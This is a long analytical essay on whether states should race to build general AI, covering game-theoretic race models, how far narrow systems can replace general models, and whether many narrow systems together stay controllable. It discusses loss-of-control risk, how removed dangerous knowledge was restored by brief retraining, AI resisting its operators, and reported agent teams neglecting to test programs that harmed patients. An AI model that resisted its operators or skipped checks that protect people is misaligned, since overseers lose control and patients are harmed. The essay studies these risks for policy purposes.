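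The shared harm matters most when the risk is low. Suppose each state's loss of control harmed only itself. At p = 4%, each state would get 60 if both built general AI and 50 if both stayed narrow, so the race would benefit them both. At p = 10%, each would get 0 if both built. They would still face a trust dilemma, because each state's own risk would be enough to make it regret building.

### The prize for winning

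Supporters of the entente could object that this game has no prize for winning. Suppose a state that builds alone gains another 100 from its lead. Building alone is then worth 100 at p = 10%, more than the 50 from staying narrow, so the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold rises from 5% to 15%. Such a prize is the best reason to think a state would build general AI even if it trusted its rival completely.

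Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state can't count on gaining a decisive military advantage from superintelligence without also accepting more danger. They derive three dangers from the two assumptions behind a race to build it: that the first state to succeed would gain this advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

One is war, because a rival that expected to be permanently at another country's mercy might attack its data centres before the system was finished. Secrecy would not solve the problem, since spies could help the rival keep pace, as they helped the Soviet Union during the Manhattan Project. If security kept spies out, the rival would have more reason to attack. It might hold back if it thought it could win the race, but it would think so only if the race was close, and a close race would leave the leader no time to spare for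 safety.

The danger of losing control also grows. If AI improved gradually, rivals could catch up or intervene before anyone gained a decisive lead. Superintelligence is therefore most likely to provide such a lead if its abilities grow suddenly, which would leave developers little time to learn to control it. In the example, a state that expects the prize of 100 should also expect a higher p. If p rose from 10% to 20%, building alone would be worth 0 even with the prize, and the states would again face a trust dilemma.

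Finally, a controlled superintelligence would give a few people in the winning country an overwhelming advantage over everyone else there. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably destroy the liberal democracy that an American project was supposed to protect. That prospect is less of a deterrent to a ruler who expects to be one of those few.

They conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice even against a racing rival, but the text makes clear that they mean a trust dilemma.

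Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which it would make sense for the United States to build. In this case, the United States believes that building carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it should take the 10% risk. Reliable inspections that reduced the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision.

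### Other models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries develop AGI at either a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to finish gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x of finishing first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

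(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 60 = 18. A shared loss c of 10 is too small to prevent a race, while a loss of 30 would make mutual restraint stable. A country should still accelerate if its rival does, because it will suffer c either way.

When the countries choose again each year until AGI arrives, their earnings in the meantime also matter. With a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone yields a net gain of 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, restraint is stable if the normal pace earns a country at least 0.9 a year more than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, the difference must be at least 8. Cooperation is therefore easier while AGI seems far away, especially if rushing towards it diverts money from already useful systems. Root (2026), in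 *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding accumulating risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the cost of losing control to exceed the value of winning. Anthony Aguirre is one of the co-authors. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. For two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

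| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | What the states should do |
|---|---|
| less than about 1.6 times | race, whatever the rival does |
| about 1.6 to 8.9 times | pause if the rival will pause |
| more than about 8.9 times | pause, whatever the rival does |

If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the two boundaries would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is ahead, a fourth result is possible, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

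Each of these choices differs somewhat from choosing narrow AI. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that keeps to the normal pace is still developing AGI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win safely. A state that gave up general AI would lose that chance, so restraint looks more attractive in both models than it would be for a state with only narrow systems. The models are better evidence that rivals could agree to develop general AI slowly than that they could agree to do without it.

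### Checking what a rival has built

In a trust dilemma, American and Chinese officials also need some way to check the promises they make each other in talks. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues' collection, think that AI in general is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a state's military and economic secrets.

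Both views could be right, because a single enormous project is easier to find than a model that already runs in thousands of offices. An agreement to build only narrow AI would be harder to check than a ban on superintelligence. Inspectors who counted chips could not tell whether a data centre was using them for one general model or many narrow ones.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and other valuable markets. This might help prevent an arms race, but a military label would not show whether a system was narrow or general.

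Sarah Kreps would rely more on openness. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so a quick race with published test results and visible use of computing power might be safer than a slow, secretive one. Openness would help two states that were both holding back, but if they were racing, it might show one of them that it was about to lose. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

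### How likely control has to be

People who think control is achievable see an ordinary arms race. At p = 1%, two states that both build general AI get about 80 each, compared with 50 each if both stay with narrow AI. Neither has reason to regret racing, and the main danger is coming second. Tegmark says Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that AI could take over, and differ from him mainly in predicting that they will not lose control.

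*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks that racing makes sense even if the risk is very high. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if an enemy attacks. But Ash argues that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country whose rival secretly built an obedient AGI would have no way to respond. He concludes that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

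The essay's reply is that this depends on how bad doom is. If winning is worth W, doom is worth −D and mutual restraint is worth 0, building alone is worthwhile only when the probability of doom is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, but only 10% if doom is nine times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be stable.

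They could answer that the risk depends on who is building. Suppose a careful state has a 2% chance of losing control, while its rival has a 20% chance. If both build, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98 × 0.8, or about 22%. Caution protects the first state very little unless it wins by enough to stop its rival from finishing. The entente therefore needs a long lead as well as good control, and trying to gain that lead could provoke the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear.

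Tegmark's claim that states should hold back whatever their rivals do requires a higher risk. At p = 50%, a state whose rival builds gets −650 whether it builds or stays narrow. But the figure for staying narrow includes a penalty of 200 for lagging, even when the rival has lost control and has no obedient AI to use against anyone. If the penalty applies only when the rival keeps control, staying narrow is worth −550 and is the better choice. With that change, a state should hold back even if its rival builds, as long as p is above about 27%. Between 5% and 27%, each state still needs to trust the other to hold back.

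## Whether specialised systems can do what general ones do

The risk a state should accept from general AI depends partly on what it would lose without it. In the invented examples, narrow AI was worth 60 to a state and general AI was worth 100. No experiment could measure the real values, because the gap between narrow and general systems varies greatly from task to task.

When a narrow system does a task better than general models, a state without general models would lose little on that task. But this isn't a reason to do without them, because a state with a general model can also keep its narrow systems and let the model run them, much as a biologist runs AlphaFold.

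### Proteins and hurricanes

AlphaFold is the usual example of what narrow AI can achieve. Entrants to CASP, a contest held every two years, predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entrant's was 2.8. The other entrants were specialised too, so the contest did not compare AlphaFold with a general model. But it is hard to see how knowing about history or law would help with this task, and DeepMind had more than 100,000 measured structures to train it on.

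Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which announced a paper in Nature, describes a hurricane forecasting model that uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict up to 15 days of weather and the path, strength and wind pattern of each storm. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. A forecast takes less than a minute, so forecasters can run 1,000 of them and see how often a storm hits a particular town. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

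The model has also beaten human experts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by 6 September the model had predicted the paths of 2026's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead. The two predicted storms' strength about equally well, but a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that three days before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main physics-based models predicted it a day or more too late.

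Human forecasters still add consistency. The model's predictions for Hurricane Lowell jumped around at first, whereas the center prefers to change its forecasts gradually. The center accepts some loss of accuracy because officials can't easily plan an evacuation around a forecast that moves every six hours. A system that only minimises forecasting errors isn't designed to make that trade-off.

Specialising in hurricanes doesn't guarantee skill at every part of forecasting them, either. Lowry says that a European AI weather model predicted storms' strength less accurately than simple historical averages did. Its developers introduced a correction in August, which cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

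DeepMind's model is also broader than some of the systems it beat. Forecasters used to rely on coarse global models for a storm's path and detailed local models for its strength. The new model predicts both, as well as ordinary weather. It is still narrow, but training on the whole atmosphere seems to have improved its hurricane forecasts.

### Finance, medicine and mathematics

Early attempts to build specialised language models had less success. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on text that was about half financial. Researchers soon found that GPT-4 correctly answered about 69% of questions in a test of reasoning about company reports, compared with BloombergGPT's 43%. BloombergGPT stayed slightly ahead at picking out names of people and organisations. However, GPT-4 was probably much larger, so its lead doesn't show that general training was better for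 a model of the same size.

Medicine followed a similar pattern. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general language model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Later in 2023, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 by improving their prompts, without medical retraining. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing medical models against the general models they were built from. With a few examples in the prompt, the medical language models did better in 12% of cases, worse in 38%, and tied in the rest.

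These results are about answering questions in words. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) reports that most systems for medical imaging and autonomous driving still use specialised models. It also cites surveys in which businesses report that generative AI tools are taking over tasks such as fraud detection and medical imaging. The two findings are compatible, since a hospital might use a general model to write its reports and a specialised one to examine its scans. A business may also switch to a general tool because it is convenient, even if a specialised one is more accurate.

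Mathematics allows a closer comparison, because specialised and general systems have attempted the same contest. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems worth a total of 42 points. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems: AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and a geometry system. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points (Google DeepMind, 2025). A year later, Deep Think, an advanced version of the company's general model Gemini, solved five and scored 35.

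The problems were different in the two years, and Deep Think had some specialised help. According to The Decoder, this included extra training in mathematical reasoning, a selection of good solutions to earlier problems, and more time to think. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%. But a DeepMind researcher said that a version without the earlier problems or any instructions about the contest could match Deep Think's score.

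By 2026 the maths Olympiad could no longer separate specialised systems from general ones. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote was the first AI to get a perfect score. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that an investor gave the same problems to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and to a system from Axiom Math, a startup that specialises in mathematics. All four scored a perfect 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

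A state that needs proofs might therefore lose little by using a specialised system, at least for problems of this difficulty. However, the specialised systems depend on general AI more than they appear to. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate ordinary mathematical problems into the formal language on which AlphaProof trained. A state with no general models would have needed another way to produce that training data.

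### Long software tasks

General models have their clearest lead in long software projects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. The paper estimates that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

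A model with a 27-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, however long the model itself takes. To do so, it may have to understand a written request, explore unfamiliar code, write a program, test it and work out why the test failed. No narrow system does all of this. A state could buy separate tools for completing lines of code and finding bugs, but its programmers would still have to do most of the work.

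The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

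Ordinary work is also messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A ministry's work probably resembles those companies' internal projects more than METR's tests, so a state should expect a smaller benefit than it would predict from the 27-hour figure.

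General models are weaker still when success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. METR rates the newest models' test designs as borderline above its standard, up from clearly below it a year ago.

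### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

A state might hope to match a general model's skill at software or law by training a system only on that field. To investigate why this might fail, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained small neural networks on an artificial task in which one skill depends on several simpler ones (*On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025).

Each network received 64 zeros and ones, along with four switches. Each switch stood for the simple skill of telling whether four particular positions contained an odd or even number of ones. The network had to learn on its own which positions those were. When all four switches were on, it had to tell whether all 16 positions together contained an odd or even number of ones.

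Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks only on a skill that combined several simple ones, and none of them learned it. Of 40 networks trained on the simple skills as well, 27 learned the combined skill within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million.

The number of possible choices helps to explain the difference. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and a network that finds 15 of the right ones still does no better than guessing, because the last one can always change the answer between odd and even. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four positions. A network that has learned the four simple skills can combine their answers, since the total is odd whenever an odd number of the four groups have odd totals.

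Something similar may happen with useful skills. A system that interprets tax law needs grammar, arithmetic and some idea of what a company is, which may be hard to learn from tax rulings. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is elsewhere. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a huge collection of text. The hurricane model doesn't either. Broad training matters most when a skill depends on others that are hard to learn from its own data.

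### Cutting down a general model

Another option is to train a general model and then keep only the part that a ministry needs. Michaud and colleagues tried both pruning, which deletes pieces of a network, and distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one's answers.

Researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to make a smaller one that recognised only even digits, with a target accuracy of 97%. Pruning, which removes parts of the trained network, produced smaller networks with less training data than distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the original, or training from scratch. They got a similar result with Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, after deleting up to 80% of one kind of component and training it further on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python code better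 than models they had distilled or trained from scratch.

This shows that pruning can make a model smaller, but not that it makes the model narrower, because Michaud and colleagues did not test whether their pruned models had lost their other abilities. They also found that deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python. If the model had stored its Python skills in one place, random deletion should have done much more damage.

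They trained networks on an artificial task with two separate families of skills, then deleted the neurons that contributed least to the first family. Some ability from the second family often survived, or came back after a little more training, because the same neurons served both. Deletion worked better when they first trained the network on the skills they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed unneeded neurons towards zero. They could then delete more neurons and could not recover the second family at all. Nobody knows whether this would work as well on a large language model, whose skills overlap in far more complicated ways.

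Other researchers try to remove particular knowledge and leave the rest alone. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues trained a language model to process text about dangerous biology as if it were noise. Its score on a multiple-choice test of that subject fell from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% it would get by guessing. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only one point. But most of the knowledge about dangerous biology was still in the model, and Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered it by training the model on ten unrelated examples.

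Leaving the knowledge out from the start lasts much longer. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. However, they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web could find much of what its developers left out.

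Distillation may offer a compromise. In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues suppressed an ability in one model and then trained a new model to imitate it. The new model learned the visible behaviour without most of the suppressed ability, which made the removal harder to reverse. Pruning may make a small model with fewer resources, but distillation is better for removing an ability.

All these methods produce a general model with gaps rather than a narrow one. They work best when the unwanted knowledge is a distinct subject. Even then, a health ministry whose model has no knowledge of dangerous viruses may get less help with vaccines. Filtering out everything a model could use to resist its operators would be much harder, because text about computers, people and deception is everywhere. A state could therefore remove a model's knowledge of nerve gas and still have most of the control problems of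 general AI.

### Hundreds of separate systems

Some supporters of narrow AI think that a large collection of specialised systems could provide nearly everything people want from AGI. They point out that most technology is specialised. Cars and aeroplanes, for example, suit different journeys, but together they take people almost anywhere. These supporters also predict that a thousand narrow networks would outperform one general network with the same data and computing power, because each would be faster and simpler to test. They offer no measurements comparing the two.

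The prediction is more plausible when the tasks have little in common. Suppose a state needs 300 systems and each costs 100 to train, so training them separately costs 30,000. If 90 of each 100 goes on skills that all the systems need, such as understanding language, a general model that learns those skills once costs 90 + 300 × 10, or 3,090. If the shared skills account for only 10, it costs 10 + 300 × 90, or 27,010, and the saving is small. Tax advice and benefits advice are like the first case, while hurricane forecasting and speech recognition are closer to the second.

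Besides training, each narrow system needs its own data, tests, security updates and staff who understand it. If a state retrained each of its 300 systems once a year, it would have to approve more than one new version every working day. A narrow system is easier to test than a general model because it has fewer uses, but the state would have to test 300 of them. Automated tools could reduce this work, and Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services leaves much of it to other AI services. But a state that relied on a general model to build and maintain its narrow systems would be depending on the kind of AI it had decided to avoid.

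Many public tasks also involve several specialised systems. Suppose a hurricane is approaching a city, and separate systems predict the wind, predict which roads will flood, find routes for ambulances and translate warnings. None of them checks for generators, so a person still has to notice that a hospital's only generator is in its basement, where it could flood. Officials do this work now and could continue, but more slowly than a general model that could read the hospital's plans. Connecting the systems automatically would save time but introduce new ways for them to fail together.

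A different proposal is meant to keep specialisation without building every system in advance. In a February 2026 preprint, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv argue that AI must specialise and that "superhuman adaptable intelligence" should replace the idea of AGI. The commentary *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was* calls this more honest and more powerful than aiming at AGI. The approach might suit a state that can't predict which systems it will need. But a system that could quickly learn any speciality would be general in the sense that matters here, and the state would have to control that system as well as the specialists it produced.

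### What a state would give up

A state seems to give up little by using specialised systems for work with a clear output, plenty of data and a reliable way to measure mistakes. Weather forecasting is the best example. Others are predicting electricity demand, examining medical scans, reading number plates and finding faults in railway tracks. Many governments already use specialised software for these jobs, and a general model would mainly make the results easier to use.

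The loss from giving up general models looks large for work that involves language and varies from case to case. A state without them would lose help with writing and repairing software, drafting laws, answering citizens' letters and comparing intelligence reports in many languages. It would also lose help with unforeseen emergencies, since no one would have built a system for them. Cyber defence may suffer most, because an attacker with a general model could look for weaknesses in all of the state's software, while the state's narrow tools would search only for the kinds they were built to detect.

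General models are not yet very good at decisions that depend mostly on judgement, such as which policy to try or whether to trust an ally, so a state that chooses narrow AI gives up little in this area at present. That could change within a few years.

A state could use these categories to make its own estimate of narrow AI's value, instead of assuming 60. Suppose half of general AI's value of 100 comes from measurable tasks, where narrow systems provide 95% of the benefit, and half from varied office work, where they provide 25%. Narrow AI is then worth 47.5 + 12.5 = 60. With a loss of 1,000 if control fails and a 1% risk from narrow AI itself, the state with no rival should prefer narrow AI when the chance of losing control of general AI is above 1% + 40/1,000, or 5%. If varied work accounts for 80% of the value instead, narrow AI is worth 39 and the threshold rises to 1% + 61/1,000, or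 7.1%. Longer time horizons raise the threshold further, because they add value mainly to the work that narrow systems do worst.

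## Whether many narrow systems together stay controllable

A state that bought narrow systems for most of its work would still have to control the whole collection. The case for such an arsenal rests on the assumption that the collection is controllable if each system is. That assumption can be false even when every system works as its designers intended, because the systems react to one another.

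### Counting the interactions

A set of n systems contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten systems have 45 pairs, 100 have 4,950, and the 300 in the earlier example have 44,850. Systems can also interact in threes, and 100 systems contain 161,700 groups of three.

These numbers are upper limits. A hurricane model and a program that reads number plates may never affect each other, and a state could reduce the links between systems by routing all data through a central office. But systems can also interact without exchanging data. If two ministries' programs buy fuel in the same market, each changes the price the other pays, and a diagram of data connections would not show this.

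Suppose a government with 100 systems can test ten pairs every working day. Testing every pair takes 495 working days, or about two years, and replacing one system means testing 99 pairs again. With 300 systems, each retrained once a year, every new version must be tested with the 299 others. At ten pairs a day, the testers could never keep up, so they would have to guess which pairs mattered.

### How errors travel

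Errors spread when one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose a flood model calculates that a road has a 70% chance of staying dry, but passes on only the word "open". A route planner then sends an ambulance down that road as if it were certain to be dry. Small errors also add up. If ten systems work in a chain, each is right 99% of the time and none corrects the mistakes it receives, the final answer is right only about 90% of the time.

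Loops can be worse, because a system's output affects its own later input. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs drove the price of one book above $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed this in 2011 and worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million after 52 rounds.

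Only one pair of systems caused this, and both used very simple rules. A government can use the number of pairs to work out how many places it may need to check, but not how much damage any pair could do.

### Aguirre's conditions

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes a "strictly controllable" system made of limited components. He accepts that some may be black boxes, but people must be able to monitor and understand how the components work together. He would give up the efficiency that AI components might gain by communicating in ways people couldn't follow.

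He also wants people to keep making the important decisions, with guarantees, ideally mathematical proofs, of limits on what any autonomous part can do. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do the same for much longer ones. He admits that a composite system might take more engineering work than one large neural network, and he describes tool AI as manageable only "probably, in principle".

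Guaranteeing each program's behavior separately would not have kept the booksellers' prices from rising, since both programs followed their rules perfectly. A limit on the final price would have, but only if someone had thought to set one. Aguirre's conditions are therefore most useful, and hardest to meet, when they apply to the combined system.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of US shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) quotes the official report, which found that the program finished in 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using people as well as programs that considered price and time.

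High-frequency traders, whose programs trade extremely quickly, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster. For example, if the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, even though there are no new buyers.

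In the flash crash of 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348 (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010). Chilton, a commissioner of one of the regulators, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of individual trades to show that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. A supervisor watching one of their programs for unusual behaviour might therefore have found nothing wrong.

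An automatic safeguard stopped the fall in futures by pausing that market for five seconds. It worked without any information about who was selling or why. But the pause did not cover other markets, and some individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

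### Patriot missiles

Reducing the connections between systems can also cause accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile-defense batteries twice fired at aircraft from their own side, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the batteries did their main job well, engaging all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they defended and almost certainly stopping at least eight.

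But friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights during the same 30 days. With about 60 batteries in the region, there could have been up to 2.5 million opportunities to mistake an aircraft for a missile. Even if the chance of a fatal mistake was only one in a million each time, the army should have expected two or three.

The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many training exercises. The batteries also received little information from other radars, so a battery could be "very much alone". More links might have prevented the accidents by letting other systems correct a battery's mistakes. A state therefore can't make an arsenal safe just by isolating every part.

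The batteries operated largely automatically, and the army had trained their operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people might react too slowly, but not for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The people in charge were present throughout, but their training and displays left them poorly prepared to overrule the machine. The Defense Science Board recommended better information sharing and more operator control.

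### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt programme shows how two accurate records can produce a false accusation. From 2015, the government compared tax office records of people's annual income with the income they had reported every two weeks while receiving benefits. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, software could divide the annual income evenly across the year and calculate a debt.

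Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Their annual income is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. The program divides this by 26 and calculates an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. It then issues a demand for repayment of benefits from the months when they earned nothing. The tax record, the person's reports and the division are all correct, but the person does not owe the money.

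A federal court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The official inquiry, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages would not be lawful. Officials went ahead anyway, and the government kept relying on averages alone until November 2019.

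Robodebt used ordinary arithmetic rather than machine learning, so better AI would not necessarily have prevented it. Ministers controlled the program in the sense that they could have switched it off on any day, but the government had lost control over whether it served its purpose, which was to recover money that people actually owed.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven system, made by Palantir, helps officers find and choose targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If an officer needed 30 minutes to check a target properly, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours, or 21 officers working 24 hours without a break.

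On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. Both could be true, since approving a recommendation is a decision even if the officer has no time to check it.

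AI's role in the strike is still disputed. The headline of a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), overstates the evidence that the newsletter summarises. Officials involved in an internal review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

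Minab is not a clear example of narrow systems failing, either, because Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Replacing Claude with several narrow programs would not have updated the old satellite images. The speed of the targeting also left people less time to notice that the images were old.

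### Teams of general-purpose agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well together. It asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500.

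The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100, or $1,445. The researchers compared one agent's choice with that of a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a different task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A state therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on another task.

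Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. The single agent's average lead across all five models fell from 24 points to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

Letting the agents chat as a group or review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to change any part of it. This is encouraging, but the study covered only Claude models.

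Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people but share something scarce, such as money or appointments. This is closer to a government in which each ministry has its own system. Across 77 scenarios, they compared teams with a single agent that served everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| What the agents shared | Team's result | Single agent's result | A change that helped the team |
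|---|---|---|---|
| a computing budget | 30% of the best possible | 64% | adding a leader that ranked jobs by value |
| time to test and release software | 81% of the best possible | 92% | telling agents which jobs came first and which to drop |
| a clinic's appointments | 70.5% success | 84.3% | stricter instructions about booking urgent patients |
| a group order or booking | met a particular request about half as often as the single agent | about twice the team's rate | blocking the order until the agent had read its messages |

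The changes worked well in some settings, such as the clinic, where they raised the team's success rate to 95.3%, above the single agent's. But a remedy for one problem could be useless for another. For group orders, letting only a leader place the order did no better than running the test again.

These findings apply only partly to narrow systems. Paliskara and colleagues found that a smaller share of agents took any action as teams grew, whereas a narrow program acts whenever its rules require it. A narrow program also can't leave a problem to another system if it has no way of detecting the problem. But this inability to detect problems could make matters worse, because the general agents at least sometimes detected harm outside their own tasks. A flood model, for example, can't detect that the ambulance planner has misread its forecast.

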